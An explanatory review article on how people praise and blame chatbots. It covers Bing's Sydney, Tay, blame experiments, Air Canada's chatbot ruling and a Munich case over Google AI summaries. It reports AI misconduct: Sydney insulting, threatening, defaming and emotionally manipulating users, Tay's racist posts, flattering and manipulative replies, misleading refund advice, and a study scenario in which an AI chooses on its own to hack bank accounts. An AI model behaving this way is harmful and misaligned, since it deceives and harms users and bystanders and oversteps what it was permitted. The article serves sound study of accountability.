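# Public praise and blame of chatbots, and its effects on trust, deployment and oversight

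## What people judge when they praise or blame a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict what words should come next. People often call these programs kind, callous or gullible, as they might a person, and many judge the program separately from the company behind it. A moral attribution is a judgment that someone or something deserves praise or blame, or has a good or bad character. Moral attributions to chatbots can change how far people trust a system, and they can push companies and governments to act.

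### Sydney and Tay

One well-documented early case is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Microsoft (2023) announced that the new Bing ran on a language model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. At first, only testers from a waiting list could use it. The chatbot's internal codename was Sydney, and it kept using that name in replies although Microsoft had instructed it not to.

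Within days, testers were posting hostile and bizarre exchanges with the chatbot. Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press (AP) reporter, asked it about its past mistakes. He writes in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, mocked his face and teeth, and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, collected more examples on his blog. When one person asked where the second Avatar film was showing, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, demanded an apology and added "I have been a good Bing". It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, that those rules were more important than not harming him.

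*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), published in The New York Times, describes the two-hour exchange that drew the most attention. Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that a person hides. It replied that it wanted to be free and powerful. Later it declared its love for Roose and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. When he changed the subject to garden rakes, it gave him a sensible buying guide, then declared its love again.

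Journalists described Sydney in terms of character. AP called it "belligerent", and The Verge headlined its article *Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar*. Roose's column, which also ran as The Irish Times' *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it* (2023), likened Sydney to a moody teenager and then to an "obsessive stalker". Yet he wrote in the same column that he knew Sydney was not sentient. O'Brien also knew this, but he told the American broadcaster NPR, in WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), that understanding the mechanism did not stop him from being deeply unsettled.

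Microsoft described the same events as a technical fault. Its review, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, attributed them to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could "confuse" the model, and to the model's tendency to match the user's tone. O'Brien had received defensive replies after only a handful of questions. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 turns per day, according to *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. In *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, published in Fortune, Mollman (2023) reported that the chatbot now gave a stock refusal when asked about its feelings.

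The cap also annoyed people. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* described a backlash on social media and Microsoft's first concession, which raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. Further increases brought them to 15 and 150, as reported in Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. The episode's overall effect on trust is unclear. Roose had written a week earlier that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine, but he now thought it unfit for human contact. Microsoft, however, was extending the chatbot to phones two weeks after the launch. Its announcement, *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*, cited more than a million people in the preview and a 71% approval rate. That rate covered search results and answers, so it is weak evidence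 of how people reacted to the insults.

Microsoft had been through something similar in 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman. Within hours of its release, Tay was posting racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. The company's explanations varied. One statement attributed the messages to the system's learning process. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". A day later, a vice president apologised on the company's behalf.

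### Who can be judged, and for what

People could blame Sydney's insults on several parties. The AI system produced the words. OpenAI was the developer, the company that trains the model. Microsoft was the deployer, the organisation that puts a system in front of users, though the two roles overlapped somewhat because Microsoft had built its own version of OpenAI's technology and connected it to live search results. The user types the prompts, and can provoke a bad reply as well as suffer from it. Roose admitted that he had deliberately pushed the system out of its comfort zone. The victim is the person harmed, who may never have used the chatbot. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, pointed out to AP that the chatbot sometimes defamed people.

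Narayanan blamed Microsoft, the deployer. ChatGPT ran on related technology and seldom insulted anyone, so he found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had, in his view, removed the guardrails. Willison guessed from the leaked instructions that Microsoft had relied on written rules and skipped the training OpenAI gave ChatGPT, in which people picked out the better replies.

Arguments about a case like this tend to confuse four questions: who caused the reply, who is to blame, who is legally liable, and who should pay. The first is factual, and nearly everyone involved helped cause Sydney's reply. The model generated the text, Microsoft's set-up let it through, and the user's questions steered it. Blame is a narrower judgment that one of them deserves criticism for their part. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and only a person or an organisation can bear it, so nobody could have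 sued Sydney. The party that should pay may be someone else. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gives the example of a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society covers the cost through taxes or insurance.

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish blame from anger, which can be directed at the weather, and from the judgment that an act was wrong, which is about the act more than the agent. A tester could therefore lose their temper at a search box, or find the Hitler comparison appalling, without blaming anyone. Blame also needs what Malle and his colleagues call warrant, meaning that people expect anyone who blames a person to give grounds, though they accept "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why" as a judgment of an act.

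Much of what the press wrote about Sydney judged its character, with words like "belligerent" and "manipulative", rather than blaming it or judging a single act. Malle and colleagues set judgments of character aside. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, observe that people rely on an agent's intentions, beliefs and desires to different degrees depending on whether they are judging wrongness, blame, punishment, praise or character. Someone may therefore be quite sure that a chatbot is rude but not know whether to blame it.

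### Seeing a mind, and finding a culprit

Mind perception is the extent to which people see a thing as having a mind. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, studied it with an online survey of 2,040 people, who compared thirteen characters two at a time. The characters included a frog, a baby, an adult man, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. For example, a respondent might judge whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more able to feel pain.

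The ratings of 18 mental capacities fell along two dimensions. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, decide and control oneself. God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience. How much a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and weakly with experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). These correlations rest on thirteen characters, none of them a modern chatbot, so the study is more useful for its vocabulary than for predicting how people will treat AI.

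Sydney's replies suggested both an ability to plan and an ability to feel. It threatened to report von Hagen to the authorities, and when another user pointed out that it could not recall earlier conversations, it wrote a long passage about feeling sad and scared. The user posted the exchange, claiming to have put Bing into "a depressive state". Readers of that passage may well have felt more pity than resentment. Experiments have since tested whether seeing a mind in a machine changes how people assign blame.

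The Path Model of Blame, which Malle and colleagues set out in the same 2014 article, describes how people assign blame for a bad event. They notice that the event broke a norm, and they look for an agent who caused it. If they find none, they may be angry or sad, but they have no target for blame. If they find one, they ask whether the agent acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, they consider the agent's reasons, and blame is slight when the reasons justify the act and greatest when they do not. If the act was unintentional, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have done so (capacity). The model does not address who deserves blame.

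Comparing a reporter to Hitler plainly breaks a norm. It is less clear whether the chatbot counts as an agent, and what people judge next depends on whether they think it does. Those who see an agent will go on to consider its intent. They may even find a reason in the output, since the reply to von Hagen presented the system's rules as something to protect. If people see a text predictor, they will look for a human agent instead and probably settle on Microsoft.

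Microsoft said it had not intended the tone, so the remaining questions are whether it had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. It seems to have had the obligation, since it chose to release the product to the public. The main dispute is over capacity. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But on 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had complained on Microsoft's own support forum about replies from an earlier version of Sydney, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing a chat feature of that name in India in late 2020.

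If the complaint was genuine, Microsoft had a warning more than two months before the launch, but that doesn't show that the people who could have acted on it saw it. Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who spotted the post, remarked that the service representative had no idea what was going on. The speed of the later cap on session length counts against Microsoft a little, because the company could have set a simple limit earlier. But it first had to know that long sessions were part of the problem.

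People normally hold whoever controls a machine responsible for what it does. If a candle burns the house down, its owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argued that neither owners nor manufacturers control machines that learn while in use, because neither can predict what the machines will do. Nobody can then justly be blamed, a problem known as the responsibility gap. Sydney only partly fits this description. Scott did tell Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love, but a company can foresee hostile replies in general without foreseeing any particular one, and Matthias himself allows that a maker may be responsible for selling a risky machine without proper warnings.

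*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different failure, in which a human who had little control over an automated system takes the blame, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the press blamed the operators in headlines, though their control room had no direct reading of a crucial water level. Microsoft similarly shifted some attention to users when it commented that Bing's bad tone "requires a lot of prompting". The idea fits the people who baited Tay less well, because by Microsoft's account they got the result they wanted.

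### Does it make sense to blame a chatbot?

Some writers think that praising or blaming a chatbot is a category mistake. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, an opinion piece about press coverage, argues that a chatbot has outputs but no behaviour, and that the Sydney story should have been about a company that failed to test its product rather than a lovelorn AI. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on the public desire to punish AI, quotes Goetze's view that an AI has no sensitivity to moral reasoning and that blaming it is "merely shouting into the void".

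The opinion piece makes one claim about what chatbots are and another that talk of their character shields companies. The Sydney coverage gives the second claim only mixed support. When Microsoft declined further comment, AP reported that "Bing itself agreed to comment" and printed the chatbot's text, which is the habit the piece objects to. But the same AP story included Narayanan's charge against Microsoft, and a remark that Willison (2023) posted on 16 February called the chatbot a "superhuman liar" while condemning whoever had lent it the authority of a trillion-dollar company. At least some people, then, can judge the program and the company at the same time. Finding out how news wording affects readers' judgments in general requires experiments.

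Others defend character words as useful description. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts what it will do. Theriault and Young (2014) note that people will credit a clock or a car with "a mind of its own" while understanding that it may lack what a real mind requires. On this view, calling a chatbot "belligerent" predicts how it will behave. Anyone who questioned the February 2023 version of Bing about its errors could expect abuse, and the word conveyed that faster than an explanation of next-word prediction would have. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, offer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy but carries no moral responsibility.

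This seems right, but predicting what something will do is different from blaming it. People who say a car has a mind of its own don't think it deserves criticism. Some evidence also suggests that people speak more literally than the as-if reading allows. Ungless and colleagues cite a study by Stuart and Kneer in which participants agreed that a robot knew harm would occur and denied that they were speaking metaphorically. They may have been wrong about the robot. Freire and colleagues describe the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, in which users read more understanding into a program's text than its mechanism justifies. Greater fluency could make the effect stronger.

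Another position is that blame may be appropriate if a system has enough agency of the right kind. The objections above suggest what that would require. Goetze objects that AI lacks sensitivity to moral reasoning, and Garthoff, another philosopher in the review by Ungless and colleagues, would reserve punishment for a robot with a genuine capacity to judge. A machine could conceivably have either capacity, so one can hold that blaming Sydney was a mistake without ruling out blame for some later system.

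It is hard to know when a system has reached that point. A language model can produce fluent moral reasoning on request, but Freire and colleagues stress that this performance does not establish the capacity behind it. Whether a machine can be blamed also depends on what blame is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace takes blame to be an emotional response to ill will. On that view, a machine would need some sort of will, not just the ability to plan well.

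Ungless and colleagues describe studies by Lima and others in which participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. The same participants doubted that punishing an AI would work as retribution or stop it from repeating the mistake. They were also mostly unwilling to grant the systems any assets or independence, which the researchers considered preconditions for punishment.

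## Experiments on whether blaming the AI relieves the company

People who blame a chatbot for a harm may still blame the company behind it just as much. Scapegoating occurs when blaming the AI leads people to blame a person or organisation less. An experiment must therefore show both that people blame the AI and that they blame someone else less as a result. Most of the research uses vignette experiments, in which people judge a short written scenario whose details the researchers vary at random.

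### Judging real failures

This line of work goes back to Shank and DeSanti's *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (2018), which used seven incidents from the news. In one, an AI judge picked mostly light-skinned winners in a beauty contest, and the media called it racist. In another, described by Giroux, Kim and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (2022), passport-photo software registered Asian people's open eyes as closed. Shank and DeSanti varied whether the incident ended in a moral violation and whether participants read about how the algorithm worked.

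A violation raised participants' ratings of how wrongly the AI had acted, but not their ratings of the organisation, the programmer or the users. The experiment compared a bad outcome with a harmless one, so it shows only that the organisation's rating did not rise, not that blaming the AI lowered it. A test of scapegoating would have to keep the bad outcome the same, make the AI seem more blameworthy, and see whether the organisation's rating fell.

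Only 43.5% of participants who read about a moral violation were certain that one had occurred. Participants credited the AI with moderate levels of awareness, intention and responsibility. Those who saw more of a mind in it also rated its behaviour as more intentional and more wrong, but this correlation cannot establish that seeing a mind in a machine makes people blame it.

A later study by Shank and others came closer to testing whether blaming the AI relieves the company. As Giroux and colleagues summarise it, participants found less fault with people who had made a decision jointly with an AI than with people who had decided alone. However, sharing a decision with an AI is different from having built the system months earlier, as a company would have.

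### Dividing 100 points

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested both parts of the scapegoating claim. The article opens with Stanford Medical Center's distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses, while some administrators and remote workers made the list. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". At least 100 residents protested, and some chanted "Algorithm sucks", though they also held signs reading "We don't trust them".

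The three studies date from January and February 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In Study 1, 180 people each read three scenarios drawn from real incidents. In one, a photo app's AI, called Mia, labelled a user's African American friends as gorillas. Participants rated how much of a mind the AI had, then divided 100 points of responsibility among four parties. On average they gave the programmer 40, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI 8.

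People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it more of the points. Each one-step increase on the seven-point mind scale was associated with about 3.8 more points for the AI and 3.0 fewer for the company. The programmer's and government's shares did not fall significantly. This too is a correlation, and people who readily see minds in machines may differ in other ways that make them lenient towards companies.

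Study 3 used the same 100 points but varied the AI's description. All 101 participants read about a video company whose AI had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. Some read about an AI named Tony, described as "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar, had situational awareness and could make intentional decisions. The others read about an unnamed AI or algorithm. Tony got 10.2 points on average and the unnamed AI 5.8. The company got 23.2 points when the AI was Tony and 29.5 when it was unnamed.

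This is the article's best evidence for scapegoating, but it depends on which statistical test is used. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Joo reported probabilities of 4% for the AI's rise and 4.5% for the company's fall, but used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. The more common two-tailed test would roughly double these figures, to about 8% and 9%.

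A one-tailed test is easier to defend for the AI than for the company. Joo predicted that the AI would get more blame, but predicted only that some other party would get less, without saying which. Study 3 had four candidates: the company, the programmer, the government and the company's AI management team. Study 1 had already suggested it would be the company, which slightly strengthens the case for a one-tailed test there. But with about 50 people in each group, the company's 6.3-point fall in blame has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

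The rise in the AI's share of the blame also did not match the fall in the company's. The AI's share rose by 4.4 points and the programmer's by 2.8, although the programmer's rise could easily have been due to chance. If Tony's personality did reduce the blame on the company, some of that blame may have shifted to a human employee.

### What a fixed total hides

Study 2 dropped the requirement that points add up to 100, so participants could give the AI more blame without giving anyone else less. The 163 participants read about an AI that had favoured high-status people for vaccines or censored important news, then rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. Some read a version in which the AI had a height, an age and hobbies. In the vaccine story, he was a tall 30-year-old named Tay, like Microsoft's failed chatbot, who liked hiking and Star Wars.

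The personal details significantly raised the AI's fault rating, from 2.36 to 3.03. The company's rating rose from 5.63 to 6.04, which was not a significant change, but scapegoating would have lowered it. Ratings for the programmers and the government also rose, by smaller amounts. The company's rating was near the top of the scale and had plenty of room to fall, so the scale's upper limit can't explain why the company got no relief.

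The two methods can give different results. Suppose a woman rates a company's blame at 80 out of 100 and its chatbot's at 20. If she instead has to divide 100 points between them in the same proportion, the company still gets 80 and the chatbot 20. The company then gives the chatbot a name and a personality, and she raises the chatbot's rating to 40 but leaves the company's at 80. Dividing 100 points in proportion to the new ratings, she gives the company 67 and the chatbot 33. The company's share has fallen by 13 points, although she blames it as much as before. Even if she blamed the company more, at 90, its share would still fall to 69.

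Study 2's averages show this pattern when converted into shares, with "not at all" counted as zero. The AI's share rises from 9% to 12% and the company's falls from 31.3% to 30.7%, although the company's rating went up. That fall is much smaller than the one in Study 3, so arithmetic may not explain all of the Study 3 fall. Some participants in Study 3 may actually have blamed the company less, but a study of 101 people is too small to tell.

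Study 1 shows the same pattern. The shares of its four parties form six pairs, and all six correlations are negative, with an average of −0.32. If four shares always add up to the same total and vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.33, because any rise in one share has to be offset by the others. The strongest correlation, −0.62, was between the programmer and the government, a pair for which nobody suggests scapegoating. The AI's correlation with the company, −0.44, was stronger than the average, but a negative correlation was to be expected whatever participants thought.

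Joo suggests instead that dividing points makes people consider each party's role more carefully, while separate scales encourage more general blame. This is possible, but participants using the separate scales distinguished sharply between the parties, rating the AI at 2 or 3 and the company at about 6. Joo also advises caution because the results depend on how the studies measured blame.

A fixed total of blame suits some decisions, such as when a court divides fault by percentage. Some mock jurors in research on AI harms also divided fault this way. In these decisions, a company with a smaller share may pay less, whatever people think of it. Separate ratings seem to be a better guide to a company's reputation and the public's wish to see it regulated.

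Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* included the qualification, reporting that participants blamed the company less "when asked to distribute blame". The press release on the same page left it out, saying that a human-like mind may make AI "more likely to become a scapegoat". The article's own conclusion also omits it.

In Study 2, the personal details made participants blame the AI more, but did not change how much they liked it, trusted it or felt threatened by it. People can apparently blame a system more without trusting it less, at least when they have only read about it.

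### An AI that robs a bank

The machines in these scenarios mostly sorted, ranked or labelled things. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a far more independent AI. In their story, a widely used AI hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank after talking with a user called Henry Brown. Participants in the UK and the US rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. They also rated the extent to which each party had caused the losses and could have foreseen them.

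In the first experiment, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided on its own to hack. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and Brown's at 45. The next experiment varied the AI's autonomy, meaning how much it determined for itself. At low autonomy, Brown ordered the AI to hack the bank. At medium autonomy, he again asked only for money. At high autonomy, he made no request but mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI set itself the goal of getting money as a way to gain influence.

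Later experiments swapped the roles of Brown and the AI, or added the company that developed the system. The table gives the average blame ratings from Carro and Lagnado.

| Scenario | Human user | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy: user orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 | – |
| Medium autonomy: user asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | – |
| High autonomy: AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | – |
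| Roles swapped: AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 | – |
| Roles swapped: AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 | – |
| Low autonomy, developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Medium autonomy, developer did too little testing | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Between low and medium autonomy, the AI's blame rose by 27 points and the user's fell by 37. Between medium and high, neither changed. Blame seems to have depended on who chose the crime, and once the AI had chosen it, also choosing the goal made no difference. Oddly, Brown got as much blame for mentioning his campaign as for asking the AI to make money quickly.

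The experiment shows that people respond to what each party did, but it doesn't show that blaming the AI reduced the blame on Brown. The result looks like relief for the user, and blame was rated on separate scales with no fixed total, so more blame for the AI didn't have to mean less for him. But Brown did something much worse in the low-autonomy story. A man who orders a bank robbery deserves more blame than one who makes a vague request, whatever anyone thinks of the AI.

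McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found a similar pattern with vehicles and soldiers. Participants blamed drivers more than people who used an autonomous vehicle, and they shifted blame towards other entities as the human became less involved in the harm. In some earlier vehicle studies that Joo reviews, greater perceived autonomy was associated with more blame for manufacturers or government. Making a machine more independent may therefore shift blame from its user to its maker.

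When the roles were swapped, so that the AI asked for money and Brown chose to hack the bank, participants gave Brown a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice. When the instruction specified the crime, they blamed Brown more than the AI whether he gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an order and an AI as more or less compelled to follow it. In the swapped stories, the AI wanted the funds for its own political campaign, a strange detail that could have affected the ratings.

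### Adding the developer

The experiment with a developer comes closest to testing whether the company escapes blame. In the medium-autonomy version, the developer had not done enough security testing to anticipate the failure. Compared with the earlier experiment, Brown's blame fell significantly, from 50 to 36, while the AI's fell from 74 to 68, which was not significant.

The user's blame rating did not fall significantly more than the AI's, so both may have dropped by similar amounts. The results therefore don't quite support the conclusion that a careless company takes blame away from the user but not from the AI. At low autonomy, where Brown had ordered the crime, adding a developer did not significantly change anyone's blame.

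The stories differed in more than the developer's presence. In the new medium-autonomy version, Brown left the AI running while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to supervise it. That ought to have made him look worse, but his rating fell, so the comparison may understate how much a negligent company reduces the blame on a user.

The developer's blame rating was 82 at medium autonomy, significantly higher than that of the AI, which had chosen and committed the crime. At low autonomy, where the developer's tests had revealed the danger and it released the system anyway to outpace competitors, its rating was 78. From low to medium autonomy, the AI's blame rose by 19 points and the developer's did not fall. This comparison is also imperfect, because the developer's misconduct changed along with the AI's autonomy. A cleaner test would vary only the AI. Still, these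 results show no sign that an AI's autonomy reduces the blame its developer receives.

The user fared differently in a final experiment, which described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. At medium autonomy, Brown's blame dropped to 28, from 50 when the AI was a single system. Participants gave the language model 70 and the tool 79, so the average for the two components was about the same as for the single system. Carro and Lagnado think that people spread responsibility over more parts and leave less for the human, even though the task didn't require this. This is the clearest case in their experiments of a description of the AI reducing a person's blame, but that person was the user, and the story included no developer.

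### Eight points or seventy-four

Participants in Joo's first study gave the AI 8 points out of 100, and those given the bank story gave it 74. These results don't contradict each other because they measure different things.

The response scale accounts for part of the gap. An AI that shares 100 points with three other parties would get 25 if all four were equally responsible, but it can get 100 on a scale of its own. The developer experiment's medium-autonomy ratings, converted to shares, are 37% for the AI, 44% for the developer and 19% for the user. The ratings from Joo's Study 2, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, are about 23 for the unnamed AI and about 34 for the one with hobbies.

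The other parties available to blame also affect the results, mainly by changing who is blamed most. In the first two bank experiments, the only alternative to the AI was the user, who had made a careless request or none, except at low autonomy. Joo's participants could blame a company and its programmers, who had built the faulty system. When Carro and Lagnado introduced a developer, participants blamed the developer more than the AI at medium autonomy, just as Joo's participants had blamed the company more than the AI in all three studies.

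Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the AI's autonomy. In the bank story, the AI takes "the initiative" and decides "autonomously" to commit a crime, whereas software that mislabels a photo hasn't chosen to insult anyone. When Brown gave the order himself, the AI's blame was only 47. Other differences could contribute, such as the kind of harm and people's growing familiarity with chatbots in the years between the studies.

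Autonomy can't be the whole explanation, because people assign some responsibility to AI systems that do very little. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared car warning systems that only alert a human driver. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the system when it was powered by AI, but not when it was purely mechanical, although they regarded both as tools. The label "AI" apparently influenced their judgments.

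The two sets of experiments agree rather well on how much people fault the company. On the same rescaled measure, the company's rating in Joo's Study 2 is about 77 with an unnamed AI and 84 with a humanised one, close to the developer's 78 and 82 in the bank story. These are rough conversions between different scenarios and wordings, so the closeness of the figures is only weak evidence. But in both sets of experiments, people still thought the company was very much at fault, although how much they blamed the AI varied widely.

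### Who users name when a chatbot manipulates them

Those scenarios told participants what each party had done, which users of a real chatbot usually have to guess. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about eleven kinds of manipulative reply, such as excessive flattery, undisclosed product promotion and prying personal questions. Participants saw each reply next to a neutral one and discussed who was responsible.

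Their answers varied with the kind of manipulation. When the chatbot spoke with the authority of a professional such as a doctor or lawyer, 22 people held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it gave confident answers whose reasoning was hidden or made up, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. When it used flattery, 6 people held the user responsible, and one complained that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

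People tended to blame the company when they saw a deliberate design choice behind the reply. One participant accused it of intentionally making the model behave this way. Those who blamed the model spoke of its biases or its "nature". Earlier research cited by Shi and colleagues found that users overwhelmingly blame the business for older kinds of manipulative design, such as hidden opt-outs on a website. With a chatbot, users can also blame the model, and the developer can truthfully say that nobody wrote the offending sentence.

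Some participants would not blame just one party. One blamed both the model and the company but thought that the company's disclaimer put it in "a grey area". Deployers control their disclaimers, so the effect of disclaimers on blame would be worth testing directly. These interviews can't measure that effect, because nobody varied the disclaimers at random, and the sample was small, young and mostly people who used chatbots several times a week or more. The interviews also don't show whether participants who blamed the model would have blamed the company more if the model had seemed less independent.

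### Blaming the AI for one's own wrongs

People have a motive to blame a machine when they are in trouble themselves. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, examined this in three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants in total. In the first, participants imagined that either they or a stranger called Alex had set a self-driving Tesla to its "Assertive" mode, and that the car had then hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 to 50, they judged themselves less negatively (−32.6) than Alex (−36.0). They also attributed more agency to the car when they were the driver (3.9 out of 7) than when Alex was (3.5).

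Both differences are small, and the study measured how capable the car seemed rather than how responsible it was. The second study used a more direct test. Participants imagined that they or a stranger had consulted Delphi, an AI that gives moral advice, and then kept $8 of $10 and given $2 to a partner. When Delphi had called the split ethical, participants rated themselves less harshly (−11.6) than the stranger (−20.8). When it had called it unethical, they rated themselves more harshly (−18.2) than the stranger (−12.9).

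When the AI approved of their choice, people judged themselves nearly seven points less harshly, but they were no easier on the stranger. They judged a stranger who had followed Delphi's bad advice more severely than one who had ignored its good advice. Dong and Bocian interpret the pattern as a transfer of responsibility to the AI. But they did not ask participants how responsible Delphi was, so its approval may simply have given people a reason to think their own choice was acceptable.

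Something similar may happen at the checkout. Giroux and colleagues found that shoppers were less willing to report an error to an AI or self-service checkout than to a human cashier, and that they felt less guilty about keeping quiet. The machine's presence seems to make a small wrong easier to live with, even if the shopper doesn't blame the machine.

A company that blames its algorithm is asking other people to accept its excuse, like the stranger in the second study. The results suggest that executives may find the excuse more convincing than the public does. In the third study, however, Delphi's approval improved participants' judgment of a selfish person of their own gender by about nine points, from −9.9 to −0.5, but improved their judgment of a selfish person of another gender by only one point. People may therefore accept "the AI said it was fine" from those they already favour.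 All three studies were about individuals, so whether this extends to a company with loyal customers is an open question.

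## Courts, mock jurors and the fault of a machine that cannot be sued

A company that blames its chatbot in court is trying to avoid liability. Since the victim cannot sue a chatbot, a judge who accepted the excuse would leave the victim with nobody to collect from. Air Canada came close to making this argument over a refund of less than C$1,000, and lost. Two years later, Google made the subtler argument in Munich that its AI had only passed on what other websites said.

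### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the site's chatbot wrote that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares and that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid C$1,630.36 for two one-way flights and applied for the reduction on 17 November.

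In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon but not the refund.

Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The words "separate legal entity" are Rivers's reading of the argument, although *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes them as the airline's own.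 Air Canada's actual argument was broader and would also have freed it from liability for what its human staff told customers.

To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it gave misleading information through a lack of reasonable care, and that a customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust one page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

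The decision is a modest precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used, so the reply may have come from a script that an employee wrote. A company using a language model could argue that nobody wrote or foresaw the reply, but that argument probably would not have helped Air Canada, because Rivers inferred carelessness from the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page, and from the airline's failure to explain it.

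Most people seem to agree with the tribunal. The pollster YouGov asked more than 18,000 people in 17 markets who was most to blame when a company's chatbot gave wrong information. A majority (54%) blamed the company using the chatbot, 26% blamed the chatbot's developer and only 3% blamed the customer. The published account gives no figure for people who blamed the chatbot itself. It is also undated, but it describes what is clearly the Air Canada case as recent, which suggests 2024.

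In a separate question, 71% thought that companies should generally be responsible for their chatbots' errors, compared with 76% for errors by customer service staff and 79% for errors on websites. The public apparently sees a small difference between chatbots and websites, whereas Rivers had written that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. The size of that difference may depend on the country, since the figure for chatbots was 81% in Great Britain, 64% in Germany and 57% in France.

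### Google's summaries in Munich

Google both developed and deployed the AI in the Munich case, so the court did not have to choose between the two roles. The parties disputed whether Google had said anything at all. The judgment, from a Munich regional court, is dated 28 May (LG München I, 2026). It made international news on 12 June, when the German broadcaster DW published *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

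In January 2026, when people typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". If they selected the suggestion, an AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results, answered "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices, including subscription traps and frequent name changes. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. The summary apparently mixed up the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

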